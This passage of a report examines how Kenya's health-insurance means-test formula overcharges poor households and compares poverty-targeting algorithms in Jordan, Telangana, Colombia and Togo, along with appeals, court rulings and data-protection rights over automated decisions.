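| 0 | none | none |
| +1 | −28% | −18% |
| +1.5 | −38% | −26% |

SHA could easily miss this when checking its own formula. If officials grouped rural households by estimated consumption, each group's average actual consumption would match its estimate (in logarithms), and the formula would look unbiased. The overcharging appears only when someone groups households by actual consumption, which requires a survey.

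A statistician could stretch the estimates away from the average until poor households were no longer overcharged on average. For the rural formula, this means multiplying each estimate's distance from the average by 1/0.46, or about 2.2. But this would also magnify the random errors. The typical error across all households would rise by almost half, and many poor families would still pay too much, some of them far too much. Cutting every estimate by 38% would remove the typical overcharge for the household in the example, but SHA would lose over a third of the revenue from everyone above the minimum. Only better information about households improves both accuracy and fairness without reducing revenue.

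### How far to trust a copy

The reporters tested a reconstruction, and SHA may have cleaned the data, filled in missing answers or adjusted the estimates in ways it didn't disclose. The data also came from surveyors in 2021, whereas households now fill in a form on a phone and have a reason to leave out possessions such as a radio. SHA told the reporters that it tries to draw answers from government databases to prevent this. If many families understate what they own, the real system overcharges fewer people than the reconstruction suggests. Rising prices could have a similar effect, because an estimate in 2021 shillings is low by today's standards unless SHA has updated it.

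The survey also contains errors. A family that forgot to mention some of its spending looks poorer than it is, and the audit then counts a reasonable estimate as an overestimate. If a fifth of the variation in rural log consumption were recording error of this kind, the typical overcharge for a household 1.5 standard deviations below the true average would be about 41%, not 63%. That would still be a serious error, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

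Regression would pull estimates towards the average even with these problems, so the direction of the error is much more certain than its size.

### The consultants' warning

SHA had heard about the problem before it launched the scheme on 1 October 2024, from IDinsight, an international data consultancy it had hired to evaluate the model. In its report, which the reporters obtained, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey included too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty, and that the data predated several economic shocks. It considered the system highly likely to miscalculate contributions without new data.

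No new national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed repairs. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high income groups, and further models would place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some of the results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight also told SHA to give people a way to contest their premiums.

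It is unclear whether the repairs helped. IDinsight estimated a slight overall gain and a 7% improvement for low-income households, but did not guarantee that the whole model would be better at launch. In Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction, the revised system put 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, summarising the investigation for Africa Uncensored, write that the consultants warned that the algorithm was "essentially unfixable".

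Both tests could be right, because they used different data. IDinsight had collected its own in 2024, while the reporters used the 2021 survey, and changes that work well for households in one year may work less well for households in another. According to the version of the investigation in The Elephant, a Kenyan online magazine, IDinsight told the reporters that it had supplied recommendations and new data to reduce overcharging, and that improving the model's overall performance was outside its contract.

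Nobody outside the system seems to know for certain which formula SHA uses. IDinsight delivered the code for the revised model to the health ministry in September 2024 and, according to its report, left implementation to SHA and the telecoms company Safaricom. More than a year later, SHA told the reporters that it was using the original model. Lishenga told Nation that SHA had quietly stopped using the mathematical formula altogether. Grace, the health volunteer at the centre of the investigation, says most people she registers are billed exactly 650 shillings. A formula with 43 traits should produce more varied amounts, so SHA may be charging in bands, but the experience of one volunteer in one part of Nairobi is weak evidence.

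Insiders gave the reporters an explanation for the rush. One described resistance within the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place" to go ahead. An engineer recalled the government asking whether the model could bring in more money. These are individual accounts, most of them anonymous, but they are consistent with the agency's conflict of interest, since it collects the premiums it calculates.

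### Leaving the correction to appeals

David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the system for a consultancy funded by the US aid agency, told Africa Uncensored that the government could either undercharge some of the rich to protect the poor, or overcharge more of the poor to protect its income from the rich. He said it chose to assess the rich correctly. He reasoned that a rich person who is undercharged will never report it, but a poor person who is overcharged will appeal.

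The formula that SHA disclosed doesn't show a choice to prioritise assessing the rich correctly, because ordinary regression gives errors for the rich and the poor equal weight. If SHA did make that choice, it must have done so in a further step, and the reporters' copy of the formula would then understate how much the poor overpay.

Khaoya is right about the incentives, but his argument also requires that poor people know about the appeal, can wait for the result and can prove their income. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, registered only after badly breaking her leg. The Elephant reports that she had to pay 7,800 shillings, a full year's premiums at 650 a month, before she could have an operation. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and had the operation a week later. Someone in her position needs a correction within hours.

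The practice Muchangi described of not considering appeals against premiums below 1,000 shillings made matters worse. A household is charged 1,000 shillings or more only if the formula puts its income above about 36,000 shillings. The system relied on poor families to appeal, but this practice excluded nearly all of them.

Bosire reports that in May 2026 SHA promised simpler procedures, faster reviews and other ways to resolve disputes, but the number of people who have appealed and the number who won are still not public. Even basic figures about the scheme are hard to check. When the fact-checkers whose guide allAfrica republished asked about the number of registered members, the president's spokesperson referred them to a real-time dashboard "with limited access".

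A large appeals system could be feasible to staff. If a million households appealed and each review took 15 minutes, about 150 officials could do the work in a year. Getting evidence is harder. SHA uses a formula because it can't observe what informal workers earn, and an official reviewing an appeal can't either. Without a visit from someone who knows the family, the official must believe the applicant, refuse the appeal, or recheck the same household details, such as the roof and radio, that produced the wrong estimate.

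For many households, the practical alternative is to leave the premium unpaid. SHA has 12.6 million informal-sector and 4.2 million formal-sector principal members, according to allAfrica. If all the formal-sector members were among the 4.78 million active contributors, only about 5% of informal-sector members were contributing. If a third of the formal-sector members were inactive, the informal share would be about 16%. Most informal workers also defaulted under the old flat fee, but a family that stops paying does not get its premium corrected and may have no cover when someone falls ill.

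### The authority's defence

SHA replied to the investigation on 6 May 2026, two days after it came out. Its best argument was a comparison with the previous scheme, whose flat fee of 500 shillings took up to 5% of some informal workers' income while high earners paid as little as 0.17%. The reporters can't rebut this, since they didn't test any alternative to the formula. An informal household earning 60,000 shillings paid 500 under the flat fee and should now pay 1,650. Even if the formula underestimated its income by 38%, it would pay about twice the old fee.

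Because of the error, however, the Murang'a couple's bill is slightly higher than the old flat fee, when the reform should have made it about 200 shillings lower.

SHA also published the distribution of premiums. It assessed 45% of informal-sector households at 300 to 500 shillings, 47% at 501 to 850, 7.1% at 1,001 to 3,499 and 0.4% above 3,500 (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Most bills are fairly low, but that doesn't make them correct. The Murang'a couple's 509 shillings would count among the 92% that SHA cites in its favour. A formula that pulls everyone towards the average would also produce very few high bills, even if many informal traders were rich.

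Members can pay in instalments under a plan called Lipa SHA Pole Pole, which makes an overcharge easier to pay but doesn't reduce it. They pay for four months in advance and spread the next 20 months over daily, weekly or monthly payments (The Star, *All you need to know about Lipa SHA Pole Pole*, 2025). A household with a monthly premium of 650 shillings would need 2,600 shillings to start.

The government's promise to pay the premiums of the very poorest could do more, provided the government can find them. SHA takes their names from social protection records. Kenya's earlier programme of free care for poor households, which began in 2020/21, relied largely on lists drawn up by village elders and health volunteers. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Who Is Poor?* reports that the programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed biometric registration and many never learned that they had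 cover. Chiefs, ward representatives and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. Because the study relied on interviews and documents, it has no error rate to compare with the formula's 39%, and it is still unclear whether the formula is fairer than the elders were.

### What the courts have done

Judges have ruled against parts of the insurance scheme several times, but the rulings have not changed anyone's premium. In July 2024 three High Court judges declared the law behind it unconstitutional because the government had not properly involved the public. The Court of Appeal suspended that ruling in September, eleven days before the scheme launched, while it considered the government's appeal.

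*Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (Kenya Law, 2025) is the case that came closest to addressing the formula. The petitioners argued that it was discriminatory to charge employees a percentage of their salary and everyone else a percentage of an estimate. Their main concern was employees, who pay on gross salary, while the means test is based on what a household has left after other obligations. The court struck out the petition in June 2025, largely because other cases raising the same issues were still pending, and did not consider whether the formula overcharges the poor.

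A stronger ruling came in March 2026, when Justice Bahati Mwamuye found that the government had violated the rights to health and dignity by launching the scheme before its systems were ready, which left patients without essential care. The judge let the scheme continue, as it had more than 18.7 million members by then, but ordered the government to file a plan within 90 days that included fair and effective means testing for informal workers, and then to report on its progress every quarter for a year (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026) adds that the judge also ordered an accessible complaints mechanism. The deadline passed in June, and it is unclear whether the government met it.

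Two later cases concern other parts of the scheme. *Petition on SHA legality transferred to Milimani court Human Rights Division* (Walter, 2026) describes a petition that disputes SHA's legal authority to perform insurance functions. In June 2026, a judge moved the petition to Nairobi to join similar cases. The other case led to the November ruling against the 2% levy, a fee on claims that pass through the scheme's information system. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the judge suspended the ruling for 120 days so that the government could consult the public and adopt the fee lawfully, and refused to order refunds.

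Under the November ruling, any new version of the fee must come with a statement explaining how the government calculated it. The same requirement for the premiums would help households, but no court has yet imposed it.

### Where oversight broke down

Outsiders managed two of the five steps from notice to compliance, disclosure and understanding, surprisingly well. This took an ombudsman with the power to demand a reply, a statistics bureau willing to share its data, and a formula simple enough to rebuild. It also took ten months of work by three news organisations, two of them based abroad, which no household could have arranged for itself. The High Court then issued an order, but it was a general one that left the government to decide what counts as fair.

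There is no good evidence of compliance. According to The Standard's *Kindiki*, the deputy president promised "a new tool" in early 2025, but SHA was still describing the original one that November. In May 2026, SHA promised only to keep refining the system as it gathers more data.

Oversight inside the government failed earlier, when the problem would have been easiest to correct. SHA's consultants at IDinsight had described it in writing before SHA sent out any bills. More training in statistics would not have helped, because IDinsight already had the skill to find the flaw. It lacked the power to delay the launch, and the officials who had that power were under pressure to meet the date.

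The court's supervision is the best remaining opportunity to challenge the means test. Justice Mwamuye ordered fair means testing about six weeks before the reporters published their audit, so he did not have the strongest evidence that the existing test is unfair. The quarterly reports give the petitioners a chance to present that evidence and to ask SHA, before a judge, which formula it is using.

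## Studies of poverty-targeting systems in Jordan, India, Colombia and Togo

Kenya uses its poverty formula to set a charge, but Jordan, Colombia, Togo and the Indian state of Telangana have used data systems to choose who gets help, so a family can lose the whole benefit because of one mistake. The evidence from Jordan and India comes mostly from interviews and official records, which show what happened to people after they were refused but not how often the software was wrong. For Togo, a statistical evaluation provides published error rates but much less information about what people could do if they were refused.

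### Jordan's ranking of the poor

Jordan launched Takaful, a monthly cash programme, in May 2019 with the help of World Bank loans. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains how the National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, chooses the recipients. The fund first checks that the applicant is Jordanian and that the household lives below the poverty line, among other conditions. An algorithm then ranks the remaining households by their income and wealth, which it estimates from 57 indicators. The fund enrols those ranked poorest first, until the places run out. In 2022 there were places for 120,000 households, which received 40 to 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192).

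About 80% of the application form comes from a registry linked to 37 government agencies, and the applicant fills in the rest. Many of the indicators are similar to Kenya's. Owning livestock or even an old car, or using a lot of electricity, makes a family look better off. A few things rule a family out, such as owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars.

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people who had applied for Takaful. It also analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups and put its findings to the fund and the Bank. This method can't produce an error rate, and many interviewees could only guess why the fund had refused them. Mariam, who lives in a poor southern village, blamed the vehicle her family uses to fetch water. She may be right, but the fund says about a quarter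 of recipients own cars.

The evidence is better for one rule, because the fund confirmed it and applicants described its effects. Applicants must declare their income and living expenses, and the fund says expenses may exceed income by only about 20%. It introduced this limit because many people had reported high expenses and no income. But families who live on credit or help from relatives may spend far more than they earn. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses on the form to avoid an error message. One man, who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant, entered an income of 300 dinars.

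A family that invents an income so that it can submit the form may move itself down the list, because the fund uses the declared income whenever it is higher than the algorithm's estimate.

The algorithm also counts only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children. The fund therefore treats most families of Jordanian women with foreign husbands as one person, however many children they have. More accurate software would apply the same rule. Hiba Zayadin of Human Rights Watch argues in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* that even a technically perfect algorithm will do harm if the policy behind it is flawed.

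The fund explained several indicators to Human Rights Watch but refused to provide the full list or the weights, which it called internal and "constantly changing". Rejected households learned only that they were "not among the poorest". The government's technical description referred to ten layers of poverty, each with 100 sub-layers. Alex Hanna, an AI researcher who reviewed the description for Human Rights Watch, said she couldn't tell from it what kind of algorithm the fund was using.

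Officials can correct the data after a home visit, and the algorithm then ranks the household again. These visits can also introduce new biases. During a video visit, an interviewer asked one couple to show "something that shows that you are really in need, something messy", a request that might put tidy families at a disadvantage.

Refused applicants can appeal, and the fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Human Rights Watch calculates that this amounts to 934 for each of the 107 employees assigned to Takaful. That is only about five per working day, but the same employees also ran the rest of the programme. The call centre looks more overloaded. Its 13 operators handled almost 30,000 calls a month, which allows about four and a half minutes per call if they take no breaks.

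The fund says it responded to 98% of grievances, but that figure doesn't show how many appeals changed a decision. The response to a woman Human Rights Watch calls Fatima, for example, upheld the decision to refuse her without giving a reason. Many people may never have complained at all. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants didn't know they could complain about the registration process.

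These findings describe the system up to June 2023. Since the weights keep changing, a household that applies today may face a different ranking.

### Can a lender act as overseer?

The World Bank had advantages that few Jordanian watchdogs had. It was financing a project of just over $1 billion that expanded Takaful, it employs economists who can test a formula, and no Jordanian minister controls its budget. According to the government, Bank staff had already tested the method on household survey data and found that it approximated poverty well. The Bank told Human Rights Watch that it was helping the fund refine the algorithm and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023.

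So the Bank could understand the system and had some power to change it. The Bank's independence is more doubtful. It has promoted poverty targeting for years and helped to build this programme, so a bad result would reflect on its advice. It defended Takaful to Human Rights Watch as one of Jordan's most cost-effective ways to reduce poverty. That may be true, but the judgement would be more convincing from an overseer with no stake in the programme.

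The Bank would also find it difficult to use its main threat, which is to stop payments. It says that 99.7% of the project's money goes directly to recipients, so poor families would lose their cash if it punished the fund for secrecy this way. The Bank has more bargaining power before it signs a loan, when it could require the borrower to publish error rates and the number of successful appeals. Someone would still have to enforce those terms, and the campaign group Privacy International has questioned whether the Bank enforces the data-protection conditions in its loans.

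A lender might therefore be good at inspecting a formula, especially where the country has few statisticians, but it's a poor substitute for an appeal body. A Bank economist might discover that the algorithm underestimates the needs of families in badly insulated flats, who use a lot of electricity to keep warm, but Fatima would still need an official in Jordan to reopen her case.

Human Rights Watch wants the Bank and Jordan to abandon the ranking and move towards universal benefits for groups such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of national income, and slightly more than 2% by 2035. If all 120,000 Takaful households had received the maximum payment in 2022, the programme would have cost about 196 million. Universal benefits would therefore need more money from the start, but they would reach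 many more people and remove the need to estimate anyone's income. The Bank defends targeting by arguing that governments with tight budgets can't yet pay for universal benefits, so much of the disagreement is about how much money Jordan could raise.

### Matching names in Telangana

Telangana's government, which had used phone calls effectively to check on farmers' cheques, uses software called Samagra Vedika to screen applicants for subsidised food. To qualify, a family must have an income below a fixed limit and no four-wheeled vehicle, among other conditions. The software searches up to 30 government databases for signs that the family breaks one of these rules. It has to work out which records belong to the same person, but it doesn't need to predict a family's income from details such as its roof or radio.

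This is hard because officials spell names and addresses differently from one database to the next. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual solution, called entity resolution:

1. The software cleans the records and puts similar ones into groups, so that it doesn't have to compare every possible pair.
2. It scores how alike two records are. Telangana appears to use names and addresses, along with dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.
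3. It treats pairs above a chosen threshold as a match and combines the records into one profile.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how many people are wrongly refused. If 100 of 1,000 applicants secretly own cars, the software might catch 80 of them with a strict threshold and wrongly assign a car to nine of the other 900. With a looser threshold, it might catch 95 but wrongly assign cars to 45. Refusals would rise from 89 to 140, and the state would save more money. If officials judge the system by its savings, they will count the additional wrongful refusals as part of its success.

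Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). He said it filtered out spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95%, compared with 84% before. If this means the software catches 95% of false claims, the figure doesn't show how many honest families lose their food, because software that refused everyone would catch 100%.

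*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that Bismillah Bee's family was among the families denied subsidized food. Bee peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. The software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The couple's entitlement had included up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

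Under the rules, officials had to check Samagra Vedika's findings and could reject them if they gave reasons and evidence, but accepting them seems to have taken less work. Physical checks also remained part of the procedure, but Bee says nobody came to her house.

Bee had learned why she lost her card, and with the help of a local charity she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials agreed that the software had made a mistake, but they still refused to restore her card. They said her family's income was too high, which the reporters say was untrue.

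The reporters interviewed more than a dozen officials, activists and excluded people. They visited three of the roughly ten families whose cases appear in a court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three. This is good evidence that officials sometimes deferred to a wrong match, but not of how often they did, because families in a lawsuit aren't a random sample.

Ranjan replied that the old system of personal visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. His concern is reasonable, because India's food programme did have a long history of theft and false claims. But an official needs very little discretion to check who owns a car, because the registration record shows the owner.

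Outsiders found Samagra Vedika much harder to test than Kenya's premium formula. Telangana refused to release the source code because the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had "rights over" it. Amnesty International then tried to test EntityMatch, the general product on which the system is based. It planned to enter invented people and see which records the software matched, but gave up after a year because access was too expensive. Even a successful test would have left some doubt about Samagra Vedika, since the state's version may have different settings.

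Amnesty observes that almost all successful outside audits have involved technology that the public agency built or owned. A state that buys software could require the supplier, before signing the contract, to give independent testers free access. The supplier still wants the sale at that point, so the state has much more influence than a researcher who files an information request once the system is running.

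### The court-ordered recheck

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Many households seem to have found out about the cancellation only when they tried to use their cards. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) quotes someone who realised the card no longer worked when the machine at the ration shop didn't recognise any of the family's fingerprints.

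The activist S. Q. Masood went to court on behalf of the excluded families. The state's High Court dismissed the case on the ground that the Covid lockdown was over, and he appealed to the Supreme Court of India. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the Supreme Court told the state, "It is not a luxury litigation". In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered the state to carry out field checks of all the cards it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay.

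The order doesn't mention Samagra Vedika. Masood complained that the state had cancelled the cards without hearing the families first, so the judges didn't need to understand the software or see its code. This approach is promising for courts with little technical expertise, because they can require an agency to visit people and hear them, whatever method it used to refuse them.

By July 2022, about three months after the order, the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. Families could have won far fewer corrections through separate lawsuits.

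The Pulitzer Center article concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongfully rejected, but the figures don't establish this minimum. Families who had lost a card by mistake were probably more likely to apply than those who knew they didn't qualify, and some successful applicants may have become poorer since the cancellation. But officials may also have repeated old mistakes during the recheck, which would make 7.5% too low. The state claimed that fewer than 5% of its vehicle and house matches were wrong. Both figures could be correct, because the state's figure measures errors in matches rather than in cancelled cards.

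Samagra Vedika can't have caused all the cancellations either, because the count begins in 2014 and the state began piloting the software in the food programme in 2016. Reporters found families whom the software had clearly harmed, but nobody has shown what share of the 1.86 million they represent.

The recheck also fell short of the judges' order to visit every household whose card the state had cancelled. The published figures cover only the households that applied, about a quarter of the total. A family that had moved or hadn't heard about the ruling could easily miss its chance to apply. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families in all would get their cards back.

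Even a family that won in court didn't necessarily get any rice. The software had also wrongly recorded Maher Bee's family as owning a car, though her disabled husband can't drive. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that she was eligible for a card, but said she would have to wait until the state next issued new ones.

In January 2024 a newly elected state government was still using Samagra Vedika for new applications, South First reported. A larger change came when it began to expand the programme and received more than 2.8 million applications for new cards between January and early July 2025. The state had approved 369,095 of these and rejected 16,391, according to Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*. About 4% of decided cases were therefore rejected, but most applications were still undecided. Teams were to visit applicants' homes to verify the applications, according to The Siasat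 Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*.

Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana* reports that the expanded programme covers 85% of the population. In August 2026 the state began distributing new smart cards, intended for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026)). Wider coverage probably helps poor families more than a slightly better matching algorithm would, because a state that intends to feed most people has less reason to look for grounds to refuse them. But it doesn't help a family whose record still lists someone else's car, unless the visiting official can correct the record.

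### Colombia and the secret estimate

In Telangana, Bee could show that a particular fact was false. Colombia's poverty classification is a harder problem, because it can misclassify a household even if every fact on the form is correct.

Many public programmes use this classification, known as Sisbén, to choose their recipients. Earlier versions scored living conditions that an interviewer could observe or ask about. Sisbén IV, which Colombia introduced in 2021, also estimates how much income a household can generate. It places households in four groups, from A (extreme poverty) to D (neither poor nor vulnerable). The National Planning Department is responsible for the formula, and municipalities interview the households.

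People can look up their own group, but the department keeps the weights secret so that applicants can't tailor their answers. Its concern is reasonable, because scores bunched suspiciously below the cut-off after local officials learned an earlier formula. But secrecy may be less useful for the new version, because faking a whole pattern of schooling, work and housing is much harder than hiding a radio, unless a corrupt interviewer helps.

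Keeping the formula secret can hurt people who appeal. Suppose a street vendor earns very little but has finished school and lives in a solid house. The formula overestimates her income, and she loses a cash benefit. She can ask the municipality to correct her record or repeat the interview, which would help if the interviewer had written down the wrong kind of floor. But her record is already correct, so the second interview produces the same answers and the formula gives the same estimate.

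The municipal clerk can see how an applicant lives but can't change the formula. That power belongs to staff at the planning department, who have never met her. The officials who run the cash programme only receive the group she was assigned to. All of them can honestly tell her that the decision wasn't theirs, and she may never find an office with both the information and the power to help.

If the department told her which answers had raised her estimate, she could better understand why she had lost. But to change the decision, an official would need permission to accept other evidence, such as a record of her daily sales or a visit to her stall.

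This problem follows from how the system divides responsibility, but that doesn't show how common such cases are. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the estimates with households' real incomes, then track the households that ask for a review and count how many are moved to a different group.

### Togo's phone records

Togo had no register of poor households when Covid arrived in 2020. Its last census was from 2011 and had no data on wealth or poverty. In April the government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that sent people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. At first it paid people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. Choosing recipients this way was quick, but it didn't necessarily reach the poorest.

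*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped Togo's government expand Novissi to rural areas. They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living conditions and matched the answers to records of each person's phone use. They used this data to train a machine-learning model to distinguish poorer users from richer ones by their phone use, and applied the model to everyone who registered.

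The programme had enough money for 29% of people in these cantons, or about 60,000 recipients. The researchers therefore measured the share of the poorest 29% that each method would leave out. They also simulated a national programme with places for the same proportion of people. The table gives the exclusion errors, calculated from their published results.

| How the government chooses | 100 poorest cantons | National simulation |
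|---|---|---|
| Informal workers, the first Novissi rule | 78% | 76% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | Not tested | 37% |

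In the actual rural programme, the model did better than every other option available at the time. With 60,000 places, it would reach about 28,200 of the 60,000 poorest people, while choosing whole prefectures would reach 23,400. Those 4,800 extra people are the best reason in these four cases to let a weak state use a complex model. People were going hungry, and the government couldn't wait for a better registry.

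The model still missed more than half of the people it was supposed to find. A full registry would have done much better, at least in the national simulation. Aiken and colleagues found that phone targeting increases exclusion errors by 9–35% compared with methods that need a registry, and reduces them by 4–21% compared with the geographic options. These are percentages of the error rate, not percentage points. The registry figure assumes a perfectly calibrated proxy means test, and a real one becomes less accurate as its data age.

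Another weakness of the rural results is that the researchers couldn't measure consumption over the phone, so they used a proxy means test to determine who was poor. That test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. They also trained the phone model to predict the same test, which may have given the model an advantage over the simpler rules. In the national simulation, where they had consumption data, a rule that gave all the money to agricultural workers did slightly better than the model.

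Selecting people by occupation is transparent because anyone can understand the rule. A refused shopkeeper would know why, and a journalist could check whether the government had followed the rule. In the rural programme, this method would have missed six more of every 100 poor people than the phone model did. Some governments might accept that in return for a rule they can explain. But a clear rule also leaves some people in need with no grounds for appeal, such as a starving shopkeeper when only farmers qualify.

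A refusal based on phone records is harder to explain. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) describes how applicants completed a short text-based survey and received their money on their phones. The model assessed them from the history of the SIM card they used. If a poor woman registered with a card that her better-off brother also used, his calls could make her look richer. As in Kenya, an official reviewing her case would have no record of her real income. People without access to a phone couldn't receive the money at all, and the rural survey's error rates don't include them because it covered only phone users.

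*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the accuracy of such models also differs between regions, so a good national average can hide a district where they work badly. The models also need regular updates. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, which removed nearly all the advantage over geographic targeting. A government that kept using the same model would soon have an opaque system with little benefit over that simpler method.

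The people who designed the method also evaluated it, though they published results that count against it, including the success of the farmers' rule. Outsiders could learn less about accuracy in Jordan or Telangana.

### Bad predictions, empty budgets and failed appeals

A poor family can miss out on aid because a system misjudged it, because the budget was too small, or because nobody corrected a mistake. These problems have different remedies, though critics often combine them into one complaint about algorithms.

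Jordan's largest visible problem is that it has too few places. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so about 280,000 would have been refused even with a perfect ranking. Some of those households weren't eligible. If the algorithm had been as inaccurate as Togo's, it would have missed 53% of the 120,000 poorest households, or nearly 64,000. The other 216,000 households refused would have been refused under a perfect ranking too. Jordan's real error rate may be higher or lower, but this illustration shows why a better algorithm can't solve most of the problem.

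Scarcity also limits what appeals can do. If the number of places is fixed, one household's successful appeal takes a place from another. Appeals can still make the selection fairer, but they can't reduce the total number refused unless the government holds some places in reserve or adds money. Telangana is different because anyone who meets the conditions in the food law qualifies. When an official corrects a record that wrongly lists a family as owning a car, that family gets its rice and nobody else loses any. A good appeals process would therefore achieve more in Telangana than in Jordan.

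In Togo, the exclusion errors already take the budget into account, because they measure how many of the poorest 29% missed out. But more than half of the country's people live below the poverty line, so even a flawless model with the same budget would have left many poor people without help. The formula's errors are hardest to separate from the programmes' limits in Colombia, because a household can't tell which of the two excluded it while the weights are secret.

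The four systems give mixed support to the argument that opaque systems entrench inequality. Togo's model was the least explainable option its government considered, but it reached more of the poorest rural phone users than the others did, so opacity alone doesn't make a system worse for poor people. The government also used the model for a temporary emergency programme, which gave its mistakes less time to spread.

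Telangana fits the argument much better. By 2018 the state was using Samagra Vedika for most of its welfare schemes, so one wrong match could threaten a family's pension or housing as well as its food. Families like Bee's had little money or influence to fight a refusal. Jordan's shared registry creates a similar risk. One resident transferred his car to his father, but officials told him their records still had his name on the title.

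There is no proof that Telangana's poor would have done better under the old system. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for the officials who made these decisions before 2016, and Ranjan may be right that many were corrupt. Masood says that people could once get answers and guidance from local officials, who now don't know why the software has refused someone. If both are right, the software may make fewer mistakes at first but leave more of them uncorrected. The state could investigate this by sending independent inspectors to a random sample of households, including those that never applied for a recheck.

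## Laws and court records: rights on paper and rights enforced

The judges who ordered Telangana to recheck its cancelled food cards relied on the old rule that officials should hear people before taking something away from them. Several countries have since added rights specifically for automated decisions. Depending on how those rights are worded, a couple like the one in Murang'a might get a genuine review of their case, a rerun of the same formula, or nothing.

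### What the laws offer

The table shows the position in five countries in December 2026.

| Country | Rule and status | What a person can ask for | Does it cover government agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, in force | Reconsideration, or a new decision not made solely by machine | Yes |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023, in force | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Yes, with exemptions |
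| Brazil | General data protection law, in force | A review, which another machine may carry out | Yes |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026, with grace periods for older systems | General information about the system | Yes, except systems used only for defence and security |
| Malaysia | Guideline issued in April 2026, not binding; AI bill still to come | An end to processing, by withdrawing consent | Not under the guideline |

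Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has consented to. Whoever makes a solely automated decision must notify the person in writing. The person can then ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that isn't solely automated.

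The Murang'a couple's premium looks like such a decision, because a formula sets it and nobody has to approve the result. The Social Health Authority could reply that the law requires it to means-test informal workers, but that exception depends on safeguards, which the authority would have to identify. The duty to notify people and reconsider decisions probably applies either way, because a duty that covered only decisions that were already illegal would make little sense.

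Section 35 requires the agency to respond within "a reasonable period", which could mean a week or a year. The agency could "reconsider" its decision without involving a person. The section also doesn't require the agency to explain its decision, so the couple might have to argue against a figure without knowing which answers produced it.

Kenya's data protection regulator filled several of these gaps in July 2026. Under ODPC's *AI Guidance Note* (2026), people can ask for a meaningful explanation of a decision's logic, and a human "with authority to reverse or modify the decision" must consider their challenge. That comes close to the causal power Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. The note covers public bodies as well as companies. In one of its examples, an insurer's outdated data leads to higher premiums for some customers, which the regulator treats as a breach of the duty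 to keep data accurate. Consultants to SHA had warned the agency about old survey data before it sent out any bills.

Nigeria's Act is similar. Adeola Oyinlade's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023 (NDPA) Restrictions On Automated Data Processing* explains that Section 37 restricts decisions that rely exclusively on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are much the same as Kenya's, but the Act is clearer that people can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) also has a full part on enforcement, with complaints, compliance orders, judicial review and civil remedies. On paper, that covers the last two steps of the chain from notice to compliance.

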